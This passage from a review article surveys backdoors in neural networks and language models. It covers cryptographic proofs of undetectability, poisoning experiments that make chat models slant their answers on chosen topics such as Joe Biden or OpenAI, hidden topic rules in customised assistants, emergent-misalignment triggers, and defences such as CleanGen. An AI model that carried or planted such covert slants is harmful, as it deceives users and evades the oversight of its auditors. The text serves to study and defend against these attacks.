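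Goldwasser and colleagues achieve white-box undetectability only for much simpler models. One is a network with a single hidden layer of random Fourier features. Its first-layer weights are random and fixed, and training sets only the output weights. The attacker follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data but draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden periodic pattern. Adding a secret vector to any input then flips the sign of every feature, which flips the classification. Distinguishing these weights from ordinary random ones would require solving lattice problems that newer encryption standards rely on. A similar construction covers random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron.

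These models differ greatly from modern language models, in which training adjusts the weights in many layers. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a weakness in the construction for Fourier features: someone without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides.

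Bogdanov and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to deep networks and strengthen the guarantee. The distributions of honest and backdoored models are so close that even unlimited computing power would barely help to distinguish them. The result applies to networks that begin with a fixed random layer that compresses the input, and whose later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The inputs must be whole numbers from a bounded range. The backdoor is a secret vector that someone can add to any input to get a very different input with almost the same output, which is a different kind of target behaviour from a slanted answer.

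### Extensions to language models and trained classifiers

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) shows how to hide the signature check from an auditor who has the weights. The paper assumes that developers routinely obfuscate their models before release, for instance to protect trade secrets. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can understand its code. The method requires *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which guarantees that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them was obfuscated.

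The method converts the trained network into a circuit of logical operations, adds the backdoor, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. Besides checking a signature, the circuit activates the backdoor only if the input contains a secret that matches a stored number. In a backdoored model, the attacker computed this number from a secret he knows, while in a clean model it is random and almost certainly has no matching secret. Telling the two numbers apart would break a pseudorandom generator, a standard cryptographic tool whose output looks random to any efficient algorithm.

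In a language model, the attacker has to hide the secret in an ordinary-looking prompt. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that this can be done with a steganographic function, which hides one message inside another. The prompt can be about anything, because the trigger is information hidden in its exact form. Paraphrasing the prompt without the key would almost certainly destroy the signature, so this is the opposite of a semantic trigger.

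The proof for neural networks assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, and the version for language models also needs the steganographic function. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues note that indistinguishability obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use. They also note that even the honest models in this setting must contain obfuscated circuits. Language models on sharing platforms do not contain such circuits.

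*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, May 2026) applies the idea to the kind of image classifiers used in practice. The attack changes the weights of a trained network's last, fully connected layers. The trigger, a faint pattern added to the image, pushes the network's internal activations in a secret direction that involves only a few of the many coordinates. The altered weights pass this signal from layer to layer until the network outputs the attacker's chosen class. Random noise in the same weights hides the change.

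To find the change, a detector would have to solve sparse PCA, which means deciding whether a collection of random vectors varies slightly more along one unknown direction with few non-zero coordinates. Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can do this when the extra variation is small enough, because such an algorithm would also find small hidden groups in large random graphs, which researchers have long tried and failed to do efficiently.

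The proof compares the backdoored model with a version of the clean model that has the same noise but no hidden direction. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this noisy version counts as clean because, if the original classifies nearly all inputs by a clear margin, the noise won't change its answers. But people don't normally add such noise to a model before publishing it. A detector that flagged the noise could not tell these two models apart, yet it might raise few false alarms on a public model collection.

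The guarantee is also weaker than with signatures. A detector's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, but the guarantee doesn't specify how fast. At realistic widths, an ordinary accuracy test could sometimes expose the attack. On CIFAR-10, the noisy clean version of ResNet-18, a standard image network, averaged 86.8% accuracy, while the backdoored version averaged 78.3%. For a vision transformer, accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%, and the trigger worked 99.6% of the time. Choudhary and colleagues also ran three existing detectors on all their models. On average, the shares of backdoored and noisy clean models that the detectors flagged differed by only 12 percentage points. The study did not test language models.

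### A game the defender can win

Most of these results concern model detection. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) instead studies input detection by a defender with white-box access.

"Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" defines backdoor detection as a game between an attacker and a defender, played over a class F of functions that output 0 or 1. The attacker first chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from F. A trigger x* is then drawn at random from this distribution. After seeing x*, the attacker chooses a backdoored function f*, also from F, which must differ from f on x* but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs from the distribution. The defender receives either f with a random input from the distribution or f* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and must decide which pair it received.

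Because the trigger is random, the attacker needs a method that works for nearly any input. An attacker who could choose the trigger and both functions together could make the two cases look identical. For example, suppose every function in F answers 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. The attacker could pick an honest function that answers 1 on the trigger x* and a backdoored one that answers 1 on another random input. In both cases the defender would see a function that answers 1 on a single random input, and an input on which it answers 0.

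The defender's chance of winning depends on the *VC dimension* of F, which measures how flexible the class is: the largest number of inputs to which functions in F can assign 0s and 1s in every possible combination. Christiano and colleagues prove that, when computing time is unlimited, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is 1/2 or 1 minus a constant times VC(F) · ε, whichever is larger. The defender can therefore win almost every time only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F).

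The defender tries to relearn the function without the backdoor. They draw a set of about 1/(5ε) random inputs, record the suspect function's answers, and use a learning method to predict the answer on the input being checked. Since f* differs from f on few inputs, at least four in five such sets contain none of them, and a prediction from one of these clean sets will probably match the honest function. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect function's answer.

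Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. Each sample then has about 200,000 inputs, and with enough repetitions the defender wins at least 99.8% of the time. If the backdoor affects one input in a thousand, each sample can have only about 200 inputs, which is too few to learn a function from a class with VC dimension 100, so the guarantee no longer holds.

This strategy takes exponential time, but a faster one exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. For some classes, defence is even easier than learning. A decision tree, for instance, reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check whether the input led to an unusually long series, because a backdoor that affects very few inputs can only be reached through a long series.

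Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of moderate size, again assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. The attacker's circuit gives random-looking answers and changes just one of them, and obfuscation hides which one. Under the same assumptions, an attacker can thus hide a backdoor from someone who inspects the model, and even from someone who already has the trigger.

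### What carries over to a topic

Nobody types a cryptographic trigger, such as a valid signature, by chance, and nobody without the key can find one by searching. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that undetectable backdoors, like the flawless backdoors in Manoj and Blum's theorem, require triggered inputs to be vanishingly rare in ordinary data. The black-box construction goes further and prevents anyone without the key from finding even one input on which the clean and backdoored models differ. A semantic trigger, however, is a public concept that many users will mention, so asking about the right politician may be enough to find such an input.

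These theorems therefore do not prove that semantic backdoors are undetectable. A backdoor with a fixed, common topic doesn't meet their definition of undetectability, which requires that no efficient test can detect the backdoor, because a test that asks about that topic would detect it. But an auditor who knows that such a test exists still doesn't know which topic to ask about, so the theorems don't provide a way to find the backdoor either.

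The search for a semantic trigger is a manageable size. A list of a million people, companies and places, with twenty questions about each, comes to 20 million prompts, while a 256-bit signature has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Deciding which answers are suspicious is harder. If a clean model gives odd answers on one topic in a thousand, the search produces a thousand false leads. With a cryptographic backdoor, a defender would easily recognize an override but has no feasible way to trigger one.

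Obfuscation could hide only part of a semantic backdoor. Its guarantee covers only pairs of programs whose outputs match on every input, and a model that slants its answers about a politician gives different outputs from a clean one. An attacker might use obfuscation to prevent an auditor who studies the weights from learning how the model recognises the politician, but anyone who asked about the politician could still see the slanted answers.

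Most of the cryptographic constructions also require the attacker to choose the weights or the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit for cases where the rule for what counts as a trigger enters training only through the labels, meaning through which examples carry the target behaviour. A training procedure that installs such a backdoor has learned the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with equally many such examples can learn it by running the same procedure. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from that many examples.

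Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, both the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule succeeded. When the rule was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. A topic is a learnable rule, so the result applies to semantic triggers planted in this way. But the defender needs inputs already labelled as triggered or not, and anyone who has those knows that a backdoor exists. Kaneko states that reconstructing the rule is a separate task from detecting a backdoor.

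The statistical bound carries over even less directly. Articles that disparage one politician may make up nearly all of an attacker's examples but only one in 10,000 clean ones, so the two distributions are easily far enough apart to meet Pichler and colleagues' condition. Yet a detector given the topic could count such articles and compare the count with the expected number. The figure of 10⁴⁶ applies to a detector that must also catch attackers who poison the data with random gibberish. Nobody has derived a comparable figure for natural text with a trigger based on meaning.

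The relearning strategy of Christiano and colleagues has the opposite problem, because a topic comes up too often. If one prompt in 10,000 activates the backdoor, the strategy can sample only about 2,000 prompts. That is already too few for a useful guarantee on a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, and large neural networks are far more flexible than that. The game also relies on a random draw, whereas an attacker chooses the topic for a reason, and without the draw nothing in the two functions shows which one is the original.

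## Experiments that tie biased answers to a topic

The proofs leave open whether ordinary training can tie a biased answer to a topic. An experiment to show that it can needs two comparisons. The clean model and the backdoored model must answer the same questions about the topic, since the clean model may already have the bias. The backdoored model must also answer questions about similar topics, since training meant to make it hostile to one politician might have made it hostile to politicians in general. Researchers have made these comparisons with varying care.

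### Summaries with a slant

Early backdoors in language models mostly forced a fixed output, such as a wrong label or a specific sentence. In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov specified only a property of the output, such as a positive tone, and left the wording to the model. They called this a meta-backdoor. A second model, such as a sentiment classifier, is used to check whether an output has the property.

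An attacker who wants flattering summaries of every article about a new politician has no such summaries to train on, and writing thousands by hand would take too long. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov instead connected a sentiment classifier to the summarisation model during training. They gave the classifier the summariser's probabilities for each next word rather than finished text. Training then made words that the classifier counts as positive more likely whenever the trigger was present. The training objective also rewarded summaries close to the human-written ones and pushed the tone the other way when the trigger was absent.

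Most of the experiments used BART, a model with 140 million parameters, and a collection of BBC articles. The usual trigger was the word "Bolshevik", which replaced a name in the article. The original model wrote positive summaries 41.2% of the time, while the backdoored model did so 65.3% of the time with the trigger and 40.3% without it. On triggered articles, the score for overlap with human-written summaries fell only from 41.7 to 40.2 out of 100.

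The claim that the summaries "stay accurate" rests on that score, which is weak evidence because it counts shared words and doesn't check facts. In one example, the original model wrote that a three-year-old lion had escaped from a national park. The positively slanted model wrote of "a badass lion", and its overlap score was slightly higher. The same classifier guided the training and graded the tone of the summaries, so the model may partly have learned that classifier's quirks. GPT-2, a small text generator, went from 48.3% positive outputs to 94.4% in the same kind of test, but its short sample passage about the lion contains the word "fantastic" three times. Human readers might have graded these texts differently.

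The paper reports a gain of 20–30% on the attacker's objective, but the detailed results vary much more. On the BBC articles, the gain ranged from 13 percentage points for insulting summaries to 38 points for summaries that suggest a disaster. On another large news collection, a positive slant gained only 2.5 points. In translation from German to English, a negative slant gained 22 points, but quality fell considerably, with the standard translation score dropping from 39.4 to 32.1. Some failures occur because of where the trigger appears in the article, or because the article is too negative for a summary to be both coherent and positive.

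The gain also varied by name. Across 15 triggers, it ranged from 8 points for "David Attenborough" to almost 30 for "Mozilla", with no clear relation to how often the name appeared in the data. It was between 22 and 28 points for three invented names, so an attacker could bias a model in advance about a person or product that nobody has written about yet.

Patent summaries show why the clean model's scores matter. Before the attack, the model's summaries were positive 83.6% of the time. After it, they were positive 91.7% of the time with the trigger and 44.3% without it. Most of this 47-point gap came from the summaries without the trigger, whose rate fell by 39 points, while the rate for triggered summaries rose by 8. A user who knew the original model would have noticed the drop without ever mentioning the trigger.

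Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tested whether the slant survives further training by someone else. After they fine-tuned the backdoored summariser on clean articles, 44.8% of its triggered summaries were positive, little more than the original 41.2%. When they trained a clean model on a dataset poisoned with the backdoored model's summaries, the figure was 53.7%.

### A hidden instruction

Once chat models could follow instructions, an attacker no longer needed a classifier to produce a slant, because a chat model can write slanted answers on request. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, used this to poison fine-tuning data. The attacker chooses a set of questions X_t, such as all questions about Joe Biden, and a "virtual prompt" p, such as an instruction to make the answer subtly more negative. Writing x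 ⊕ p for the question with the instruction attached, the backdoored model M should behave as follows:

M(x) = a response to x ⊕ p if x is in X_t, and a response to x otherwise.

The user never types the instruction p, and it doesn't appear in the training data. Yan and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate questions about the topic and OpenAI's text-davinci-003, the teacher model, to answer them with the instruction attached. They then removed the instruction and kept the questions and answers. The model has to learn from these pairs what the instruction was and when it applies.

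They put 520 such pairs into the 52,000 examples used to train Alpaca 7B, an early chat model based on Meta's Llama, for a poisoning rate of 1%. They then asked 200 new questions on each topic, and ChatGPT judged whether each answer was positive, neutral or negative about that topic. The clean models answered the same questions.

| Negative answers | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
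| Clean Alpaca | 0% | 6% | 10% |
| Clean Alpaca, instruction attached to the question | 11% | 21% | 25.5% |
| Backdoored Alpaca | 44.5% | 72% | 32% |
| Teacher, instruction attached to the question | 44% | 76.5% | 34% |

A further control rules out the extra questions alone as the cause of the change. Alpaca models trained on the same questions with ordinary answers gave negative answers 0.5%, 4% and 8.5% of the time.

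The backdoored model was therefore much more negative than a clean copy that was given the instruction openly, and about as negative as the teacher. Yan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI was the easiest target and abortion the hardest because the pre-training data contain less about OpenAI, so there is less to override. But the teacher's answers were also most often negative about OpenAI and least often about abortion, and Alpaca was unlikely to become more negative than the answers it was trained on. The differences between topics may therefore come mostly from how often the teacher answered negatively.

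Biasing the answers positively also worked, although the share of positive answers had less room to rise. It rose from 82.5% to 93% on Biden, from 82% to 97% on OpenAI and from 35.5% to 73% on abortion.

GPT-4 rated the backdoored model's answers to general questions 5.0 out of 10, compared with 5.1 for the clean model's. On questions about Biden, the clean model's answers scored 7.3 and the backdoored model's scored 5.3. The teacher model's rating fell by a similar amount when that model received the instruction, so the drop seems to reflect the bias itself and not a poorly executed attack. Yan and colleagues read the answers and found the bias hard to identify without consulting other sources.

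### How far the slant spreads

Yan and colleagues also asked the backdoored models about nine similar topics for each target. After the attack targeting Biden, negative answers rose from 0% to 1.5% for Kamala Harris and from 35.5% to 36% for Donald Trump. The largest change among the 27 topics came from the attack targeting OpenAI, which raised negative answers about DeepMind from 6.2% to 11.5%.

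With about 200 questions per topic, a rise of five points somewhere among 27 comparisons could be chance. But in all three sets, the largest rise was in the topic that a text-similarity measure ranked closest to the target (Harris, DeepMind and euthanasia). If the changes were random, this would happen about once in 729 experiments (9 × 9 × 9). The slant probably does spread a little to closely related topics, but the attack is still narrow.

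A type of task can also be the trigger. In another experiment, the hidden instruction was to insert a harmless print statement into any Python program. The backdoored model did so in 39.6% of its answers to Python problems and 3% of its answers to Java problems, while the clean model never did so in Python. The teacher inserted the statement 95.7% of the time when given the instruction openly, so Alpaca learned this behaviour much less completely than the negative tone.

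The figures for similar topics also show that a clean model can be much more negative about some topics than others. Clean Alpaca gave negative answers 35.5% of the time about Trump, never about Biden, and 52.2% of the time about censorship. By the formal definition of a semantic backdoor, it might already have one about censorship. Someone who had only the model backdoored on abortion, with no clean model for comparison, would find 32% negative answers on abortion, 30.5% on capital punishment and 54.6% on censorship, and would have no reason to single out abortion.

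Even a tester who suspects the right topic can miss a slant of this size. Suppose the tester knows that the clean model answers negatively on abortion 10% of the time, asks twenty questions, and flags the model if five or more answers are negative. If the answers are independent, this test flags a clean model about 4% of the time and misses the backdoored model about 18% of the time. The Biden and OpenAI attacks would be much easier to confirm.

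### Fewer examples and larger models

In the attack on Biden, negative answers reached 26% with 26 poisoned examples and 40% with 52, or 0.1% of the training set. Raising the poisoning rate above 1% did not increase the effect. Some test questions are purely factual, such as whose vice president Biden was, and leave little room for a negative answer. The print statement attack had no effect below a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

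The effect of so few poisoned examples depends on what else is in the fine-tuning data. Alpaca's original training set contains just seven instructions that mention Biden. Yan and colleagues added ordinary questions and answers about him to a set with about 260 poisoned examples. Negative answers fell from 44.5% with none added to 21.5% with 260 added and 13% with 520. With the same number of poisoned examples, the print statement appeared in 29.3% of answers when the data contained no other Python exercises, 17.1% with the 131 that Alpaca's data normally include, and 1.2% with about 520.

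This supports the argument that honest data on the trigger topic dilute a backdoor, but the protection came from ordinary examples in the fine-tuning data. Llama's pre-training data must have included a great deal about Biden, and a few dozen fine-tuning examples still changed how it answered. No developer can supply ordinary fine-tuning examples for every person and company that someone might want to attack.

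Model size made less difference. When Yan and colleagues repeated the experiments on Alpaca 13B, the negative slant was about as strong as on the 7B model, but the print statement appeared less often. They suggest that the larger model was better at ignoring a line of code unrelated to the question. For larger models they used LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Negative answers rose between 7 and 65 billion parameters, from 33% to 40.5% on Biden, from 61% to 72.5% on OpenAI and from 16% to 28% on abortion. The clean models stayed between 0.5% and 15.5%.

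In a smaller test, Yan and colleagues poisoned a commercial model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which trains a customer's own copy of a model on examples the customer uploads. The poisoned model gave negative answers on Biden 29% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the clean model. When each question came with a request for an accurate and unbiased answer, the rate fell to 12%. The same request had almost no effect on Alpaca's slant. The service accepted the slanted examples in 2023, but they did not affect the model that other customers used.

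GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 65-billion-parameter Llama both date from 2023, and the models in wide use today are far more capable. The LoRA results don't suggest that size alone protects a model, but they can't be used to predict how a current model would respond to 52 examples.

### A hundred hostile answers

Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler experiment in *Propaganda AI* (the revised version of *Propaganda via AI?*), using four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used LoRA to fine-tune each model on 100 questions about a public figure, all with negative answers, and 100 questions on unrelated subjects, with mixed positive and negative answers. The paper conceals the person's name, but the test questions cover his career, music, fashion and public statements. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training data and later scored the answers from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive).

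| Model | Average score, public figure | Average score, other subjects | Negative answers, public figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.0 | 3.8 | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2 | 3.6 | 81% |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.3 | 3.5 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.4 | 3.4 | 73% |

These figures compare two sets of questions after fine-tuning but don't show how the same models answered questions about this person beforehand. Suppose the clean Mistral model would have scored 3.0 on the public figure and 3.8 on other subjects. Fine-tuning would then account for only 1.0 of the 1.8-point gap, and the rest would reflect his existing reputation.

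When Min and colleagues ran their detector, RAVEN, on unmodified models, it flagged Llama-3.1 for consistently negative answers to a question about the same person. So a clean model's average for him could well be lower than its average for a random mixture of subjects.

The revised paper adds two controls: the models before fine-tuning, and models fine-tuned on the same schedule but with shuffled labels on the examples about the public figure. Min and colleagues report that the two controls behaved alike and that answers on other subjects shifted by no more than two percentage points. But the main text doesn't include either control's scores on the questions about the public figure, so the size of the effect is still unknown.

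Fine-tuning almost certainly had some effect. About 87% of the answers about the person used phrases such as "so-called innovation", and many brought up old controversies that the question had not mentioned. A clean chat model rarely writes like that. It is less clear what the models learned to react to. The other subjects in the training data were unrelated to him, and the published comparison includes no similar musicians, so the results would look much the same if the models had learned to write negatively about celebrities in general.

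The attacker's task was also easier in this experiment than in Yan and colleagues' work. Half of the training examples were hostile, compared with 1% or less for Alpaca, and the resulting answers were openly dismissive.

### Topics compared with trigger words

Das and colleagues tested whether a topic or a trigger word produces the stronger bias, and which is harder to remove. They ran more than 1,000 evaluations, mostly on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the topics and questions from the Alpaca experiments. Because their attacker builds the model, they tried poisoning rates of 5%, 33%, 50% and 100%. GPT-5-nano scored how negative each answer was, from 0 to 1, and the untouched model averaged 0.13. These scores measure average intensity, so they are not comparable with the percentages of negative answers above.

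Three of the attacks used only a topic as the trigger. Virtual prompt injection (VPI) used slanted answers written by GPT-4, while plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used slanted answers from Llama-2 itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained the model to prefer a slanted answer to a normal one. Two other attacks required trigger words, such as "instantly" or "lorry", in addition to the topic. The composite attack (CBA) needed several trigger words in different parts of the prompt, and EmbedX changed how the model represented the trigger words internally.

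Das and colleagues then applied two defences meant to remove a backdoor without knowledge of the trigger. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal activations change more smoothly from layer to layer. CleanGen runs a clean model alongside the suspect one and replaces any token to which the suspect model gives a much higher probability than the clean model does. The table shows averages for the negative attacks over all topics and poisoning rates. Before any attack, the model scored 0.46 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

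| Attack | Trigger | Negativity | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI | Topic | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| SFT | Topic | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| DPO | Topic | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| CBA | Words | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| EmbedX | Words | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally more effective than word triggers for negative bias. Most of that advantage comes from VPI, and they attribute VPI's success to GPT-4's better answers. Without VPI, the topic attacks average 0.25 and the word attacks 0.22. Even that topic average is partly an artefact of one DPO model, which has the highest score in the comparison, 0.61. Its MMLU score had dropped to 0.21, below the 0.25 expected from random guessing, so the attack had damaged the model badly enough for a user to notice.

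With plain fine-tuning, the scores on Biden showed no effect at the three lower poisoning rates (0.13, 0.11 and 0.13), then rose to 0.44 at 100%. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 showed the same jump. However, at 100% the training data contain no ordinary examples, so the model may have become negative about everything. Das and colleagues did not test similar topics, and a multiple-choice test would not reveal a change of tone. This doubt applies less to VPI, which already scored 0.45 on Biden when 95% of the data were ordinary.

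They also report that positive bias is hard to induce. The best attack moved the score only from 0.13 to 0.10. This may be partly because the scale measures only negativity, so neutral, approving and glowing answers all score at the bottom. Yan and colleagues counted positive answers directly and found that they doubled on the topic of abortion.

Topic triggers were not consistently harder to remove than word triggers either, although Das and colleagues expected them to be, because the change might be spread more widely through the model. CROW failed against VPI, and in one version of the attack on Biden, where a slanted passage followed each normal answer, it raised the negativity from 0.45 to 0.67. But it removed the plain fine-tuning and DPO attacks more completely than it removed EmbedX, a word-triggered attack. The clearest difference was in the damage to the model, which had MMLU scores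 of only about 0.3 after CROW was used against those two topic attacks.

CleanGen reduced every attack to about the level of the untouched model, with almost no loss on MMLU. It requires enough memory to run two models at once and a clean model for comparison. In these tests, the clean model was the original Llama-2 that the researchers had modified to make the backdoored versions. Someone who downloads an altered copy of a well-known model may be able to get the original too, but no clean original is available if the developer planted the bias before the first release.

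## Experiments on whether models learn a meaning or a word

A model can react to a name, such as Ed Wood's, without having learned anything about the person. If every poisoned example contains the same word, the training data do not favour learning the concept over the word, because both predict the target behaviour equally well.

A defender would like to know whether the model learned the name or the concept. A filter that replaces the name with "a politician" disables the backdoor if the model reacts to the name, but if the model has learned the concept, the filter fails whenever the rest of the text shows who is meant.

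### A test for semantic triggers

Two kinds of input can help determine whether a model has learned a meaning or a word. One refers to the trigger topic in words that did not appear in the poisoned examples, such as by identifying a politician by the office he held. The other uses the trigger word in a different sense, such as in a question about flights from an airport named after him.

| Input | Model that learned the word | Model that learned the meaning |
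|---|---|---|
| Wording from training | Target behaviour | Target behaviour |
| New wording, same meaning | Normal answer | Target behaviour |
| Same word, another sense | Target behaviour | Normal answer |

The new wording used for testing must not share words with the training wording. Hughes and colleagues used "POTUS Joe" and "Joe Biden" for training and testing, but both contain "Joe". A model can also learn a cluster of words that tend to appear with a topic, and would then react to many paraphrases without having learned the topic itself. Inputs that use one of these words in another sense help to rule this out.

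### Names and keywords

A model can learn a trigger name largely as a string rather than as a reference to a person. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small open models on tasks such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They added the name "James Bond" to 150 training examples and mislabelled them. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the full name produced the attacker's label 87% of the time, "James" alone 43% and "Bond" alone 41%, compared with about 20% for a name that was not a trigger. Above that 20% baseline, each half of the name had about a third of the full name's effect.

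Reversing the words in "James Bond" weakened the backdoor considerably, while "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" still partly worked. Sivapiromrat and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the words' embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent tokens. A reader might take "James Bind" for a misspelling of the spy's name, but "James" alone could refer to anyone. A reaction to "007" would be better evidence of a semantic trigger.

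They then trained models on additional pairs of words with similar embeddings, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land". With the most similar pairs, the success rate of "James" alone rose to 71%. The added pairs made the backdoor respond to more inputs, but "Jim Bar" and "John Land" share no meaning with James Bond, so a trigger that tolerates changes in wording is not necessarily a concept.

Some studies call keyword triggers "semantic". In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), a semantic trigger is a set of one to five ordinary words from a field, and the backdoor activates when a query contains all of them in any position. Ordinary words hide the trigger well, but a paraphrase that drops one of them should keep the backdoor from activating.

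A topic trigger can also become a token trigger when other researchers reproduce it. Yan and colleagues used virtual prompt injection to slant a model's answers on a topic. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared its own attack with virtual prompt injection, but began every triggered instruction for the latter with the words "Discussing OpenAI". This version of virtual prompt injection succeeded 98–99% of the time in the instruction-following tests, which shows only that the models learned a fixed phrase.

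### A topic rule in the prompt

In *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) used topics as triggers without relying on any keyword. They studied customised assistants, such as those in OpenAI's GPT Store, whose builders write instructions that users cannot see. The assistants in the experiment classified the sentiment of texts as positive or negative, but their hidden instructions included a rule to give every text on a certain topic, such as world news, the same label regardless of its tone.

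The researchers did not alter the texts, so a model could follow the rule only by recognising the topic. They made this easier by instructing the model to give the topic of each text before its sentiment, and they included four worked examples to show the format. Zhang and colleagues tested six models: Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku. Positive and negative texts were equally common, so a model that did not follow the rule would still give the attacker's label about half the time. The table shows the range of attack success rates for each set of topics.

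| Texts | Trigger topics | All six models | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia entries | Villages, plants, albums, films | 89–100% | 94–100% |
| News | World, sport, business, technology | 59.6–100% | 93–100% |
| Product reviews | Toys and games, pet supplies | 47.5–100% | 99.5–100% |
| Text messages | Spam | 78–97% | 96–96.5% |
| Text messages | Legitimate messages | 49–91.5% | 58.5–69% |

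The rule also had little effect on GPT-4's accuracy on news articles about other topics, which was 98.3% without the rule and between 95.7% and 98.3% with it.

The attack worked poorly when legitimate text messages were the trigger. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in telling spam from other messages. A model has to recognise a category reliably to use it reliably as a trigger. The category is also unusual because legitimate messages can be about anything and share only the fact that they are not spam.

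The experiment shows that models can apply a condition based on meaning when someone states it in plain words. It doesn't show that such a condition can be hidden in their weights, because the researchers put the rule in the prompt, where anyone with access could read it, and did not train the models. A model trained on poisoned data has to work out the condition from examples, which is harder.

### Ducks and formatting tags

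In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Rohan Saxena tested triggers that models did learn through training. Emergent misalignment means that training on one narrow kind of harmful answer makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions too. Saxena fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on bad medical advice. Each training prompt ended with an instruction to put the response between start and end tags.

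He then asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to medicine, such as what they would do as world leader. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excluded gibberish.

With the tag instruction, 12.2% to 22.8% of answers were misaligned, depending on the model, compared with 0% to 1% without it. The training data contained no normal answers, so a backdoor can depend on its trigger even when the model is trained without untriggered examples. The results hardly changed when Saxena added harmless medical advice without the tags.

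The separation was weaker for other kinds of harmful advice. After training on risky financial advice, the three models gave misaligned answers 21% to 40% of the time with the instruction and 6% to 16% of the time without it. Saxena suggests that ideas such as risk and investment are so common in general knowledge that the model cannot easily confine what it learned about them.

One experiment tested whether Qwen had learned the wording or the meaning of the instruction by rephrasing it. Qwen gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time with the original wording, 11.2% with a close paraphrase and 10.0% with a vaguer one. Both paraphrases contained the same two tags, so a model that reacts partly to the tags and partly to the words around them would give similar results.

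The duck experiment used ordinary language instead. Every training prompt included an instruction for Qwen to start its response with "it looks like a duck". The "quacks" variant did better than this trained phrase (23.8% against 17.5%). Saxena also tried "it walks like a duck", which gave 17.5%, and "it's probably a duck", which gave 15.0%. The last result shows that the model does not need the words "like a duck".

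But all four phrases contain "duck", so the model may just react to that word. It may also react to any request to open with a set phrase, if the variants kept that part of the instruction. The comparison without a trigger removes the whole instruction, so it cannot rule out either explanation. Testing two more phrases would help, one about a bird that quacks, without the word "duck", and one about something unrelated, such as "it looks like rain".

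The higher rate for "quacks" is also weak evidence. The results for the four phrases correspond exactly to 14, 19, 14 and 12 misaligned answers out of 80, which suggests the sample was smaller than the 400 answers per condition given in the paper. With 80 answers each, a gap as large as 17.5% versus 23.8% would arise by chance about a third of the time.

### Tone as a trigger

A model is more likely to learn what its training examples have in common when their wording varies. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) traces this approach to Chan and colleagues in 2020. They put an idea, such as Asian ethnicity or the job of waitress, into texts that all had the same label, so that a model would associate the idea with the label.

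Liu and colleagues used emotional tone in a similar way. They had a language model rewrite ordinary instructions in an emotional style without changing the task. For example, a plain request to correct a sentence might become an angry demand with capitals and swearing. They described emotions by whether the feeling is positive or negative and whether it is intense or subdued. The target output was a fixed sentence stating that humanity should not dominate artificial intelligence.

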